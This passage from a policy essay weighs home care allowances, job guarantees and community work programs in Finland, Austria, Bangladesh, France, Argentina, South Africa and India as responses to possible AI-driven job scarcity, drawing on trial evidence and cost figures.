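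Gruber and colleagues also followed mothers for 12 years after their first child was born. Those eligible for a higher supplement still worked and earned less after the allowance had ended. Earlier studies of such allowances had mostly looked at short-term effects on work, according to *Increased flexibility in childcare arrangement* (2024), which examines Sweden's version. In *Back to work or stay at home?* (2021), Österbacka and Räsänen found that an extra €100 prolonged home care in Finland by two to three months but no longer had any effect by the time the child turned two. The evidence is therefore stronger for a delayed return to work than for lasting damage to a career.

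The child penalty is the percentage by which mothers' earnings fall behind fathers' after their first child. In Finland it is about 70% when the child is one, far above the Danish figure, and Gruber and colleagues attribute almost the whole difference to the allowance. The average allowance is around €500, so they multiply their estimates for €100 by five, using the estimates that follow mothers over time. Their main estimates imply a much smaller effect. Five times €194 is €970 a year, so removing the allowance would raise the average earnings of mothers of one-year-olds by 15% and cut a 70% penalty only to about 65%. In the long run the Finnish penalty falls to about 20%, much the same as in Denmark, which has no such allowance.

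The main Finnish results do not cover fathers' employment, so they cannot show whether fathers worked more to make up for the lost earnings.

### The children

Nurses and doctors at Finnish child health clinics give all children the same simple tests, such as drawing a cross or naming colors. Children whose mothers had been eligible for a higher supplement failed them more often, but did no worse on tests of movement. As teenagers, they were slightly less likely to enter academic high school and more likely to have a criminal conviction. Gruber and colleagues also found lower college enrollment, but they treat that result very cautiously because it disappears when they restrict the analysis to people old enough to have enrolled.

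For every 100 families, an extra €100 a month led about 1.3 more mothers to be out of work and about 1.8 more children to fail a test. The effect on test results looks large by comparison, possibly because many other mothers stayed at home a few months longer but still earned enough in the year to count as employed. The true effect on the children could also be smaller than the estimate, and it was not statistically significant in one of the researchers' alternative analyses.

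A change in Finnish day care fees provides a separate check. Each town had its own fee schedule until 1997, when a national schedule lowered fees for some families and raised them for others. For each €100 a month that a family saved, mothers' employment rose by 1.57 percentage points. Children were less likely to fail an early test. Somewhat more of them entered academic high school, but that increase fell just short of statistical significance. There was no clear effect on crime.

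### Why older siblings did better in Norway

In *Home with Mom*, Bettinger, Hægeland and Rege (2014) found that the older brothers and sisters of children who qualified for Norway's cash benefit when it began in 1998 got better marks in tenth grade. They compared changes in these children's results with changes among children who had no sibling young enough to qualify. They attribute the improvement mainly to mothers working less, and not to changes in family income or fathers' work.

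When a mother stays at home with a baby instead of using day care, her seven-year-old still goes to school and has her at home afterwards. The same decision could therefore help the older child and hold back the younger one. Gruber and colleagues cite a study by Drange and Havnes that is consistent with this. It used a lottery for Norwegian day care places and found that children who started at age one or two had better language and math skills at six or seven.

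The effect on the younger child also depends on who would otherwise have looked after them. In Finland the usual alternative was public day care, where many of the staff had college degrees. Norwegian families in earlier decades relied more on informal child minders, so for some toddlers, their mother's care replaced care that was less stimulating than a Finnish day care center's.

German results are also mixed. Gruber and colleagues report in their review that a payment in the state of Thuringia lowered boys' skills but not girls'. In *Who Benefits from Cash-for-Care?*, Collischon, Kuehnle and Oberfichtner studied a national subsidy that began in 2013 at €100 a month. The subsidy reduced mothers' work in western Germany, and children's development improved in the one western state where they had data. A government can't tell whether home care is good or bad for children without knowing how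 good its day care is.

### A reward for care and a tax on work

A payment that a parent loses by using day care affects work in two ways. It gives her more money, so she can better afford to stay at home. It also reduces what she gains by taking a job, much as a tax on her wage would. Suppose a Norwegian mother could take home 25,000 kroner a month from a full-time job. Day care would cost her at most 1,200 kroner, the national cap in Statistics Norway's *Foreldrebetaling i barnehager, januar 2026* (2026).

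| Kroner a month | At home | In work, with full-time day care | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0 | 23,800 | 23,800 |
| Cash benefit, which ends with full-time day care | 7,500 | 23,800 | 16,300 |
| The same sum, which she keeps in work | 7,500 | 31,300 | 23,800 |

The cash benefit cuts the mother's gain from working by nearly a third because she loses it when she uses a day care center. A payment she could keep would not reduce that gain. If the child's grandmother looked after the child for free, the mother could have both her wage and the cash benefit. The benefit therefore discourages work most among parents whose only child care option is a day care center.

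The Finnish fee reform helps separate the effect of having more money from the effect of a change in what work pays. Lower fees left working families with more money. If only that mattered, mothers would have worked less, but they worked more because a job now paid better after the cost of day care. With OpenResearch's unconditional payments, which recipients kept when they worked, households' other income fell by only 28 cents per dollar received. The Finnish figure of 71 cents is for mothers of one-year-olds, who may be more willing than other people to leave work, so the condition on the Finnish payment probably does not explain the whole difference.

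### Recognition and responsibility for care

Feminists have argued for and against paying women to care at home. In the 1970s the Wages for Housework campaign demanded that the state pay for this work, arguing that employers depend on it and get it free. Having her own money also gives a woman some independence from her husband. The Finnish allowance provides this to a degree, since a mother can claim it even if she has never had a job.

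A related argument for such an allowance is that it gives parents a choice. *How to Support Work-Family Flexibility*, from the Institute for Family Studies, an American family-policy group, points out that parents can use the money to stay at home or to pay a relative. A state that subsidizes only day care offers nothing to parents who would rather not use it. But a basic rate of €377.68 gives care work little recognition, and few mothers could live on it without a partner's wage.

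Opponents argue that couples have a financial reason for the lower earner, usually the mother, to stay at home. If the father takes home €2,500 a month and the mother €2,000, the family loses €500 a month less when she stays at home. She then misses a pay rise or two, so the difference is larger by the time they have a second child. This can happen even if neither parent believes that care is women's work. In *After the Family Wage* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser warned that paying carers would leave women doing most of the care for lower incomes than men. She preferred to reorganize jobs so that men could do as much care as women.

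The Finnish evidence fits the critics' account better. Either parent can claim the allowance, but mostly mothers do, and a higher payment lowers their employment. A government could reserve some months of payment for each parent and pay enough that the higher earner could afford to take them.

### If paid work were scarce

Gruber and colleagues treat lower employment among mothers as a harm. It usually is when employers are short of staff, because the economy loses the mothers' output and the state loses their taxes. But if AI left ten applicants for every job, an employer could fill a mother's job within days, and the wage would go to someone else. Lower employment among mothers would then be a way of sharing out the remaining jobs.

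A home care allowance would free up few jobs for other people. If each €100 lowers employment among mothers of one-year-olds by 1.27 percentage points, an average allowance of €500 would keep about 6% of them out of paid work. In a country with 50,000 births a year, that is about 3,000 jobs. The number would be smaller if many mothers had no job to give up.

Keeping children at home would also eliminate some care jobs, although care and education are among the fields in which OpenAI and Sperling hope to create jobs. If one day care worker looks after four toddlers, four mothers who stay at home free up four jobs but eliminate one at the day care center. A town short of money might still prefer that parents stay at home. The City of Oulu's *Financial Support for Private Early Childhood Education and Care* lists a day care voucher worth up to €1,707 a month for a child under three, about three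 times the highest national allowance for one child.

Mothers would bear nearly all the burden of sharing work in this way. The allowance stops when the child turns three, and a woman who had given up her job would then have to look for another when there were very few. She might welcome three years at home if fathers took them too and everyone expected to spend part of their life outside paid work. If only mothers stayed home, men would keep most of the remaining jobs.

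A government could avoid part of this problem by paying all parents of young children the same sum, whether or not they had a job or used day care. This would cost more, because working parents would also receive the payment. But unemployed parents could send a two-year-old to day care without losing the money, and day care centers would keep their staff.

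## A job compared with cash: Marienthal and a Rohingya refugee camp

Cash can replace some or all of a lost job's pay, but people may miss other things about working. Two trials give some idea of how much these things matter. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluated a job guarantee in a small Austrian town. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared giving Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work with giving them the same amount of cash without work.

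### What the unemployed lost in the 1930s

Marienthal, a settlement in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, depended on a single factory. When it shut during the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described the devastating results in a 1933 book. One woman told them that she wanted the factory back not only for the money, but because alone at home "one isn't really alive". Lazarsfeld later helped review over 100 studies of unemployment from the Depression. According to Kasy and Lehner, this research generally found that unemployed people lost their confidence, purpose and sense of time, and became apathetic rather than politically radical.

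Jahoda later listed what a job supplies besides pay. It structures people's time, brings them into contact with others outside the home, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognized place in society and keeps them active. She called these the latent benefits of work and called pay the manifest benefit. But the people of Marienthal became poor when they lost their jobs, so the study could not show how much of the harm came from poverty.

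### A job guarantee in the same town

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months, and 112 people qualified. They first had about eight weeks of training. Benefit recipients had to attend the training but could refuse the job without losing benefits. No one who got an offer refused it. A new social enterprise employed 45 people, 22 took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, and 13 found jobs without a subsidy.

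The social enterprise's employees looked after children, restored furniture, maintained public gardens and helped older residents with daily tasks. Staff adapted the hours and duties to each person's health and family obligations. Everyone earned at least the collectively agreed minimum wage, about €1,500 a month in 2020, when the average wage in the town was €3,308.

Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the program, sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of people with similar ages, education, health and histories of unemployment. They then chose at random which member of each pair would start first. The early group was due to begin work in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021. The researchers surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the late group had just started training.

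The early group had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the late group, most of whom were living on unemployment benefits. The table gives some of the other results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. The 95% ranges come from the researchers' standard errors.

| Outcome | Late group | Early group | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from money worries | 44.2 | 64.1 | 19.9 | 5.6 to 34.2 |
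| Social recognition | 61.5 | 75.3 | 13.8 | −1.9 to 29.5 |
| Activity | 55.5 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 0.1 to 22.1 |
| Social contact | 56.9 | 65.4 | 8.5 | −4.8 to 21.8 |
| Shared purpose | 55.3 | 61.6 | 6.3 | −6.4 to 19.0 |
| Structured time | 67.0 | 72.1 | 5.0 | −7.0 to 17.0 |
| Overall wellbeing | 58.4 | 73.2 | 14.8 | −0.1 to 29.7 |
| Physical health | 75.9 | 83.1 | 7.2 | −3.4 to 17.8 |
| Freedom from anxiety | 75.9 | 80.6 | 4.8 | −11.3 to 20.9 |
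| Freedom from depression | 64.4 | 68.9 | 4.5 | −9.6 to 18.6 |

Every measure in the table improved, but only about 42 people answered these questions, so most of the estimates are very uncertain. Kasy and Lehner count the gains in recognition and wellbeing as statistically significant because they test only for an improvement, which is an easier standard to meet. They also list time structure and social contact among the program's benefits, although neither gain is significant even by that standard.

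Their main measure of what work provides, an average of the first six rows, rose by 10.8 points, or by 8.9 points without the row about money. These figures include people in the early group who were not working. If all the benefits came from having a job, the effect on someone who worked would be about twice as large.

The late group soon started work too, so to measure longer-term effects the researchers surveyed people in three similar towns who had also been unemployed for at least nine months. In February 2022, participants in Gramatneusiedl scored 13 points higher than this comparison group on both the main measure and social status. The groups still showed no clear difference in anxiety, depression, physical health or the number of people they had contact with. Participants reported only about €136 a month more income than people in the other towns, so money alone probably does not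 explain why they felt better. But only 30% of the people in those towns answered the survey, and they may not have been typical.

Some of the benefit seems to have come before the work began. In February 2021, the late group already rated their own social status about 11 points higher than people in the other towns rated theirs, perhaps because they knew a job was coming. The pandemic may also have affected the first survey, because a workplace was one of the few places where people could regularly meet others that winter.

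### The same pay with and without work

The Austrian participants earned more when they started work, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the job from those of the money. The trial in Bangladesh could, because the researchers paid two groups the same amount and gave work to only one of them.

Hussam and colleagues recruited 745 refugees aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women. None had worked in the previous two weeks, and formal employment is illegal for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. According to a screening questionnaire, 78% were depressed. The researchers assigned whole blocks of the camps at random to one of three groups for eight weeks, starting in late 2019.

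| Group | People | Weekly pay | What they did for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 415 | 450 taka ($5.30) on average | About three days of work and a short survey |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | A short survey |
| Comparison | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | A short survey |

On working days, people walked around their block four times and marked on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbors were doing, such as eating, napping or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organizations would use the information to improve services. Many made mistakes in the first weeks, but the quality of their work improved, and at least 98% completed it every week.

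The work improved depression scores by 0.24 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of this size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to a score better than about 59% of that group. A year of weekly counseling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps reduced depression by 0.15 standard deviations.

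An index combining depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, control over one's life and a sense of stability rose by 0.21 with work and by 0.06 with cash alone. The increase with cash was not statistically significant, even though the payment at least doubled what a refugee could spend. Life satisfaction was the only part of the index that improved substantially in both groups. People who worked also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. The test results are useful because people can't easily raise their scores to please an interviewer.

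After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing (66% in the abstract of Hussam and colleagues' published article). The researchers then offered this group up to 200 taka ($2.50) to answer a short survey instead of working. About 55% of all the workers turned down the full 200 taka, roughly what the average participant had in savings at the start. Some may have hoped the organization would hire them again. But giving randomly chosen participants a certificate to show future employers had no measurable effect on their wellbeing.

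### Why the work helped

Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that a more structured day or more company explained the benefits. Workers who were given a calendar with their working days marked felt no better than other workers. The small increase in conversations happened on days off, and people who had been idlest before the trial did not benefit more than others. Doing the work itself seemed to matter, since people's wellbeing declined as more days passed after their last shift.

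The clearest explanation was that workers felt more valuable to their families, ranking their value 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who received only cash did. Men ranked themselves higher if they worked and lower if they received cash without working, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Depression followed a similar pattern, although the evidence for differences between men and women is weaker than the evidence for the main results.

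In Marienthal, too, recognition rose the most of Jahoda's latent benefits and time structure the least, though with so few people the order could be due to chance. If recognition is the most important benefit, the value of a job depends heavily on what other people expect. A man on a generous UBI may feel useless if his family expects him to earn, but enjoy the free time if they don't.

Such expectations might weaken if AI left many people without jobs, but the two places give little reason to expect that. Most of Marienthal was out of work in the 1930s, and only 11% of the refugees had worked in the month before the trial, yet people in both places still wanted jobs. However, they were poor, and the refugees had fled mass violence and were living in a camp with little to do. Someone with a secure income, a garden and a sports club nearby might gain much less from spending two and a half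 hours counting neighbors' activities.

The jobs were unusually pleasant. The Austrian program tailored jobs to the people who took them, and the work in the camp was light and part-time, with a fairly kind employer. Nobody had to take either job. The results support offering work to people who want it, but they do not show that forcing someone into a hard or pointless job would improve her wellbeing. Hussam and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other places and types of work.

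### Whether care or volunteering could do the same

Neither trial had a group that volunteered or cared for a relative instead of taking a paid job, so neither can show directly whether those activities provide the same benefits. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organized something similar for themselves but did not, and take this as a sign that working for an employer has a value of its own. But there is no reason to count the neighbors unless someone wants the results, whereas a food bank needs help whether or not it pays. The refugees' willingness to work an extra week unpaid also suggests that people can value organized work without a wage, although most had just been paid for eight weeks of it.

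In Barcelona, life satisfaction rose more in the training groups, where many people had started jobs, than in the community program. But those jobs also paid a wage, and many people assigned to the community program were not taking part, so we can't determine from these results how much someone would benefit from volunteering regularly.

Caring for a relative at home provides some of the things on Jahoda's list more reliably than others. A woman who looks after her father has plenty to do, a good reason to do it and a routine built around his needs. But she may see few other people, and her work may go unnoticed outside the family. Some British carers valued their part-time jobs as a break from caring, and many employed carers in Burgenland found caring exhausting. The mothers and daughters who do most of this work may need time away from it more than they need another reason to do it.

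In the Rohingya trial, work seemed to add less to the benefits of cash for women than for men. Many of the women already spent a lot of time looking after children, which may have given them some of what men got from the work. But men were also the traditional earners, so receiving money without working may have hurt their pride more. To find out, researchers could offer unemployed people the same income and randomly assign them to a paid job, organized volunteering or neither. They could study carers by paying them all equally and giving some of them regular help from an aide.

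### Costs and displaced jobs in Austria

A job guarantee could fail to reduce unemployment if the new jobs replaced existing ones. For example, a local firm might lay someone off if the social enterprise took over its gardening work. To check for this, Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of seven other towns. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched Gramatneusiedl's past unemployment and other characteristics, and published the weights before the program began. Ebreichsdorf counted for 49% of the average, Zeillern for 20% and Rußbach for 13%.

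By April 2021, the program had cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of the working-age population. If every guaranteed job had displaced another worker, short-term unemployment should have risen from about 3% to 4.5%, but there was no clear increase. Total unemployment fell by around one percentage point, though about three in ten of the comparison towns did equally well without a program, so this fall could be due to chance. It is therefore unlikely that every new job displaced an existing one, but some may have.

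Kasy and Lehner found no sign that people approaching nine months without work stopped looking for a job because the state would soon offer them one. Newly unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns.

The table shows what the authorities spent per long-term unemployed person each month on labor market programs and benefits over the whole program, minus the social enterprise's revenue.

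| Euros a month | Gramatneusiedl | Comparison towns |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, training and other programs | 858 | 127 |
| Unemployment and other benefits | 234 | 723 |
| Total | 1,092 | 850 |

The guarantee therefore cost €242 a month more than the usual mix of benefits and programs. The extra cost was higher until the end of 2022, averaging €388 a month. Kasy and Lehner say this was matched by €390 a month in extra income for participants. They estimate that about 30% of program spending returned to the state through taxes and social insurance contributions. That would be about €257 a month in Gramatneusiedl, so the net extra cost over the whole program may have been close to zero.

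A much larger guarantee might not be so cheap. The original participants made up only about 1.5% of the local labor force. If AI eliminated a fifth of the jobs in a town with 4,000 workers, the town would have to find useful work for 800 people, which would be much harder to do without taking customers from local firms.

### France's zero long-term unemployment areas

France has tried a similar idea on a larger scale since 2016. In each participating area, usually with 5,000 to 10,000 residents, a local committee identifies people who have long been shut out of work and want a job. A specially created company hires them on permanent contracts, without selecting among applicants, and lets them choose their hours. The company can provide only services that local businesses don't already offer. Employees visit isolated older people, repair and resell goods, distribute food and help people use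 computers.

France's national auditors, the Cour des comptes, found in *L'expérimentation « Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée »* (2025) that these services met real local needs. They also found that flexible conditions brought people with few other options into work, including disabled people, single parents and people caring for relatives. An earlier evaluation committee had reported better wellbeing among participants. For carers, choosing their hours could be a considerable advantage over Burgenland's jobs, where the father's care level determines the contract.

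The auditors put the public cost at €28,000 a year for each full-time job in 2023. ATD Quart Monde, the anti-poverty group behind the idea, had argued that the jobs would pay for themselves because long-term unemployment already cost society up to €18,000 per person a year. Even if that estimate were right, each job would still cost about €10,000 a year more than it saved. Government inspectors concluded in 2019 that the savings were smaller than the founders had expected. The companies struggle financially because their productivity is low and they cannot take on profitable work that would compete with other firms.

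By the end of 2024 the scheme employed 3,290 people previously shut out of work, in 83 areas. The Cour des comptes judged that the scheme could spread to only a limited number of places because it depended so much on committed local groups. The court recommended adding a few areas a year and helping more employees move into ordinary jobs, though moving them would be difficult if AI had left few ordinary jobs.

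On November 19, 2026, the National Assembly voted 258 to 3 to make the scheme permanent, according to Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026). The law, dated November 30, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026) reports that it secures the legal future of about 4,000 employees in 85 areas, but the government still has to issue detailed rules. Local authorities can choose whether to take part, so the law does not give every long-term unemployed person in France a right to a job.

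The scheme's funding is less secure. France's départements, the local authorities that run much of its social assistance, paid €7.5 million toward it in 2024, alongside €57.1 million from the state. In May, a committee of the Sénat (2026) removed the requirement for départements to take part. Laurent Grandguillaume, who leads the association that promotes the scheme, says in *La loi TZCLD enfin adoptée !* (2026) that the Assembly approved the Senate's version of the bill. Denis Prost, the scheme's vice-president, warns in ASH's interview *TZCLD crée des dynamiques vertueuses*, published after the vote, that 1,200 jobs could disappear unless the government secures their funding.

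## Community work programs in Argentina and South Africa

The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl had to find work for 112 people. Argentina put about two million households on a community work program within a year, and South Africa has run programs for hundreds of thousands of people since the 2000s. At that scale, local officials have to find useful work for everyone, check that people do it, and make sure that places don't go to officials' friends and that participants don't replace regular staff.

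### Argentina's rapid start

At the end of 2001, Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt, froze bank deposits and gave up its fixed exchange rate with the dollar. Within a year, the share of people in poverty rose from 37% to 58%. In January 2002 the government introduced Jefes y Jefas ("Male and Female Heads of Household"), which paid 150 pesos a month, about half the average household income per person. Officials intended it for unemployed heads of household with a child under 18 or a disabled dependent, and advertised it as universal.

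The government added the work requirement slightly later, after reports spread that people who did not need the money were claiming it. Officials could not check who was unemployed because over half of Argentina's workers had informal jobs, so participants had to spend at least 20 hours a week on community work, training or school, or take a private job with a six-month wage subsidy. Municipalities organized the community work with local nongovernmental groups, and together they paid for most of the tools and materials.

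Local authorities had to arrange 20 hours of activity a week for each of two million participants, or 40 million hours a week in total, during a deep recession. This was much harder than sending out the money. *Social Protection in a Crisis* (Galasso and Ravallion, 2004) reports that the government spent about US$500 million on the program in 2002, roughly half a percent of GDP, but that year includes the months when the program was still small. Paying two million people 150 pesos a month comes to 3.6 billion pesos over a full year, or about 1% of Argentina's GDP in 2003.

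### Who joined and what they gained

Galasso and Ravallion evaluated the program for the World Bank, which lent part of the money for it. They used a household survey from October 2002 to compare participants with similar people who had applied but were still waiting, about 4,800 people in all. The table shows their estimates of how participants would have fared without the program.

| October 2002 | Without the program | With the program |
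|---|---|---|
| Employed | 37% | 86% |
| Unemployed | 30% | 4% |
| Outside the labor force | 33% | 10% |
| Hours of work a week | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| Participant's own monthly income | 84 pesos | 173 pesos |

About half the participants gained work because of the program. Roughly half of them would otherwise have been unemployed, and the rest, mostly women, would not have been looking for a job. Argentina's statistics office assumed that every participant would otherwise have been unemployed, and so credited the program with cutting the unemployment rate by 5.8 percentage points. Galasso and Ravallion estimated the reduction at 2.5 points.

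A government that uses such a program to help people who have lost jobs to AI should expect a similar response, with many places going to people who had no job to begin with. This makes the program a more expensive remedy for unemployment, but it also gives an income to people who had none of their own.

Galasso and Ravallion's preferred estimate is that participants gave up about 50 pesos a month in other earnings, such as pay from odd jobs, to do the work, so the payment left them about 100 pesos better off. The payments reduced the share of Argentines who could not afford enough food from 29.6% to 27.5%, but hardly changed the overall poverty rate.

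Jefes y Jefas reached poor people fairly well even though officials often ignored its eligibility rules. About half the participants came from the poorest fifth of families, and nine in ten were below the official poverty line. But a third of participants did not meet even a loose version of the criteria, and about 80% of the adults who met that version received nothing. Trabajar, the smaller program that Jefes y Jefas replaced, had strictly enforced 30 to 40 hours of work a week, and 80% of its participants came from the poorest fifth. Few people with better options will work that much for low pay, so a strict work requirement can direct money to the poor without a means test. But such low pay would do little to help a laid-off bookkeeper with a mortgage.

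Enforcement of the work requirement was patchy. About 80% of participants reported doing some work for the program, but only 64% said they did the required 20 hours. The World Bank had made its loan conditional on the vast majority meeting the requirement, with a target of 90%. The 64% figure is self-reported and may be too high. Most of those who said they met the requirement reported exactly 20 hours, and Galasso and Ravallion suspect that some overstated their hours to match the rule.

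### Mothers and the family benefit

Nearly all participants lived with children or a disabled relative, and 69% were women. In the mid-2000s the government began moving many of the mothers to a family benefit, Familias, which paid more to mothers with more children. Familias required mothers to keep their children in school and take them to health checks, but not to do community work.

Supporters of the change thought that a woman raising several children was already working, and that adding 20 hours of community work was a burden. Critics objected that the government was treating mothers as unemployable and sending them back to unpaid care, although many had valued working outside the home. The 2002 evaluation doesn't settle the dispute, because the many women who took up the work could not get the 150 pesos any other way and may have wanted only the money. A government could find out which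 mothers prefer by paying the same amount for community work and for care at home, and letting each mother choose.

### South Africa's three programs

Argentina created its program in response to a sudden crisis, whereas South Africa has had mass unemployment for decades. The Institute for Economic Justice's *From Stability to Full Employment* (2026) counts over 12 million unemployed people, or 42.1% of the labor force, including those who have given up looking for a job.

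The Community Work Programme usually gives participants two days of work a week. TIPS, a South African research organization, says that people who get a full-time public job for a few months often fall back into poverty when it ends. Regular part-time work adds a smaller but lasting sum to whatever else participants earn. Residents and a local committee help decide what counts as useful work, which can include care. Places are limited, so the program is not a job guarantee.

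South Africa's Community Work Programme paid R110 (110 rand) a day, or R880 for eight days a month, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Committee COGTA welcomes new draft Community Work Programme policy*, from around 2022. For an eight-hour day, that is R13.75 an hour, when the ordinary minimum wage was above R23. South African law allows a lower minimum for public works, but Sidimba's *Government takes action on Community Work Programme amid national minimum wage demands* (2025) reported that participants demanded the ordinary minimum that year. Raising pay from R13.75 to R23 an hour without increasing the wage budget would eliminate about 40% of the places.

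An older government article, *People's work policy is definitely working*, shows roughly what a place costs. It reports a budget of about R3 billion for 2016–17, of which 70% went to participants. The government expected about 245,000 people to have benefited by the end of that year. That is around R12,300 per person, though keeping a place filled all year would cost more if some people left and were replaced.

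The Expanded Public Works Programme is older and covers many more kinds of work. Departments, provinces and municipalities use it to hire people for road maintenance, conservation, waste collection and community health, according to Engineering News' *Expanded Public Works Programme*. It has also paid people to care for sick neighbors at home and to work in early-childhood centers. OpenAI and Sperling want to expand these kinds of care jobs, but short contracts suit them badly because frail people and toddlers need the same carer for longer than a road crew needs to finish a stretch of road. Even a new infrastructure pilot, which the public works minister presents as offering longer work, lasts only eight to ten months.

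South Africa's Social Employment Fund, which the government set up in 2021, pays nonprofit organizations to hire people for work that benefits their communities. The trade and industry department's brochure *Presidential Employment Stimulus Supporting Social Employment* (2021) says the aim is to build on what these groups already do. Each organization must be able to employ at least 1,000 participants for an average of 66 days over nine months, according to AT News' *Presidential Employment Stimulus 'Well On Track To Deliver Work Experience'*. WCEDP's *Local Economic Development programme* reports that the fund provided work for more than 100,000 people through 37 organizations in just over two years.

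Funding for South Africa's Community Work Programme has become less secure. In January 2025, budget cuts put participants' pay at risk, according to the South African government's *Minister Velenkosini Hlabisa engages COSATU and SAMWU on CWP contracts*. The program had over 260,000 participants a few years ago. SAnews' *Government sets aside R423bn to strengthen municipalities and traditional governance* gives a figure of about 186,000 for 2026. That is about one participant for every 65 unemployed South Africans. The Treasury is also reviewing more than 100 employment programs across over 20 public institutions and aims to merge some of them, according to the 2025 budget speech on Acts Online.

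### India's legal right to work

India has run a much larger program that guarantees work by law. Under a 2005 law, rural households could demand up to 100 days of unskilled manual work a year, and about 50 million households used the program in a typical year. In December 2025 India replaced the law with one that promises 125 days. The new scheme took over on July 1, 2026, according to Outlook Money's *VB-G RAM G Act Replaces MGNREGA*.

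The old law required payment within 15 days, but wages often arrived late. A laborer with no savings may have to borrow at high interest while she waits, or stop asking for public work. The new law also sets a limit of a fortnight. If officials do not provide work within 15 days of a request, the state government owes the applicant an unemployment allowance.

These promises may be harder to keep because the central government will no longer fund whatever work people demand. People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* describes the change to a set allocation for each state. Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), the government's case for the law, argues that set allocations make budgets predictable without weakening the guarantee, and estimates the total annual cost at about 1.51 trillion rupees. Spread over 50 million households,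 that is about 30,000 rupees each, or 242 rupees for each of the 125 days, which must cover materials and administration as well as wages. The budget will therefore be enough only if many households use far fewer days. This was also true of the old scheme, under which few households completed their 100 days.

The new law also stops public work for 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find laborers and wages do not rise. Pressley wants a job guarantee to pressure low-wage employers, but India protects them from that pressure during the busiest part of the year.

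### Supervision and patronage

India's government found works that existed only on paper, machines doing jobs meant for laborers, and officials bypassing digital attendance checks. South Africa has had similar problems. In eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, the auditor general found that the Expanded Public Works Programme had paid dead people, invented people and people with other government jobs. The municipality had no attendance records to prove that the people paid had worked. The payments totaled R3.28 million by October 2022, according to BusinessTech's *Millionaire ghosts haunting South Africa* (2025).

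Dean Macpherson, the public works minister, withheld the municipality's program funds for 2026–27 until it corrected the problem. *EPWP funding to eThekwini for next financial year* (Macpherson, 2026) explains that his department coordinates the program but has no access to municipal payrolls. It can look for anomalies in the data that municipalities report, but only the municipality can confirm that someone turned up for work. Withholding the money protects the budget, but honest participants may lose their work as a result.

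Other participants described corruption in hiring. In *Public Works and Infrastructure Dept Budget Vote 2026/27* (Macpherson, 2026), the minister reported on meetings with nearly 4,000 participants and residents around the country. They complained of political gatekeeping, manipulated lists and demands for sex in return for jobs.

Local officials have this power because places are scarce. If 2,000 people in a town want 50 places, whoever draws up the list can demand a favor from each of them. A job guarantee would weaken this power, because people could still insist on a place if one official turned them away. Argentina came closer to a guarantee in the first months of Jefes y Jefas, when it accepted huge numbers of applicants, but political brokers were still involved. About 10% of participants in one survey had registered through a broker, and brokers reportedly typically took around 50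 of the 150 pesos each month.

Auditors gave the department that runs the Community Work Programme a qualified opinion for 2021–22, meaning they could not fully accept its accounts. All three of their reasons concerned the program. Members of Parliament then asked whether participants were doing useful work at all.

### Useful work and displaced jobs

According to the government's 2016 article, participants in Gauteng province cleared 1,051 illegal dumps, maintained 2,076 community gardens and repaired 2,058 desks, and 10,800 children benefited from their work in day care centers. These figures measure the work done, and some of its benefits are obvious, such as a cleared dump, but they don't cover how much the children learned or whether the dumps filled up again.

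Daily Maverick's *There were 656000 matric passes in 2025 but where are the jobs* (2026) describes a young barber who helps children with letters and numbers seven days a month and is using his pay to replace the tools he lost. His work displaces nobody if the school had no money for a classroom assistant. The article is an opinion piece by someone whose organization works with the Social Employment Fund.

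A government review of South Africa's Community Work Programme proposed steering participants toward filling potholes, cutting grass, recycling waste and dealing with water leaks and sewage spills, according to the government's *Minister Thembi Nkadimeng presents Community Work Programme review*. This would make the work more visibly useful, but municipalities already employ people to do these jobs. At R110 a day, a municipality that needs its grass cut could get 22 days of work a month from three participants for R2,420 instead of hiring a regular employee.

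Some evidence suggests that Jefes y Jefas replaced some regular jobs. About half of the participants whose main activity was their program work said they worked for the public sector. People who had been public employees before the crisis were also more likely than similar applicants to be in the program. This fits reports that municipalities short of cash had signed up their own staff, although former public employees may just have had better contacts. Galasso and Ravallion did not measure how many jobs the program displaced.

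Governments therefore have to weigh the usefulness of the work against the risk of displacing paid workers, because the tasks that matter most to residents are often ones that a public body should already be paying someone to do. Sperling's rule that states must maintain their own spending would help, but to enforce it, officials would have to know what a municipality would have spent without the program. The risk of displacement is lower when programs give extra help to people whom no public service reaches, such as lonely pensioners or children who struggle to read.

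### Leaving the programs

South Africa's government lets people stay in the Community Work Programme for as long as their circumstances do not change, because it does not expect new jobs to reach the poorest areas soon. The government now wants to prepare more participants to leave, through training and help with starting businesses.

Bizcommunity's *Thousands of lives transformed through the Social Employment Fund* reports that of 3,312 people who left the fund, 55.8% moved into formal jobs, 34.5% started small businesses and 9.6% went on to study or train. These shares add up to 99.9%, which suggests that the partner organizations did not count people who went back to being unemployed. Some of those who found jobs would have found them without the fund.

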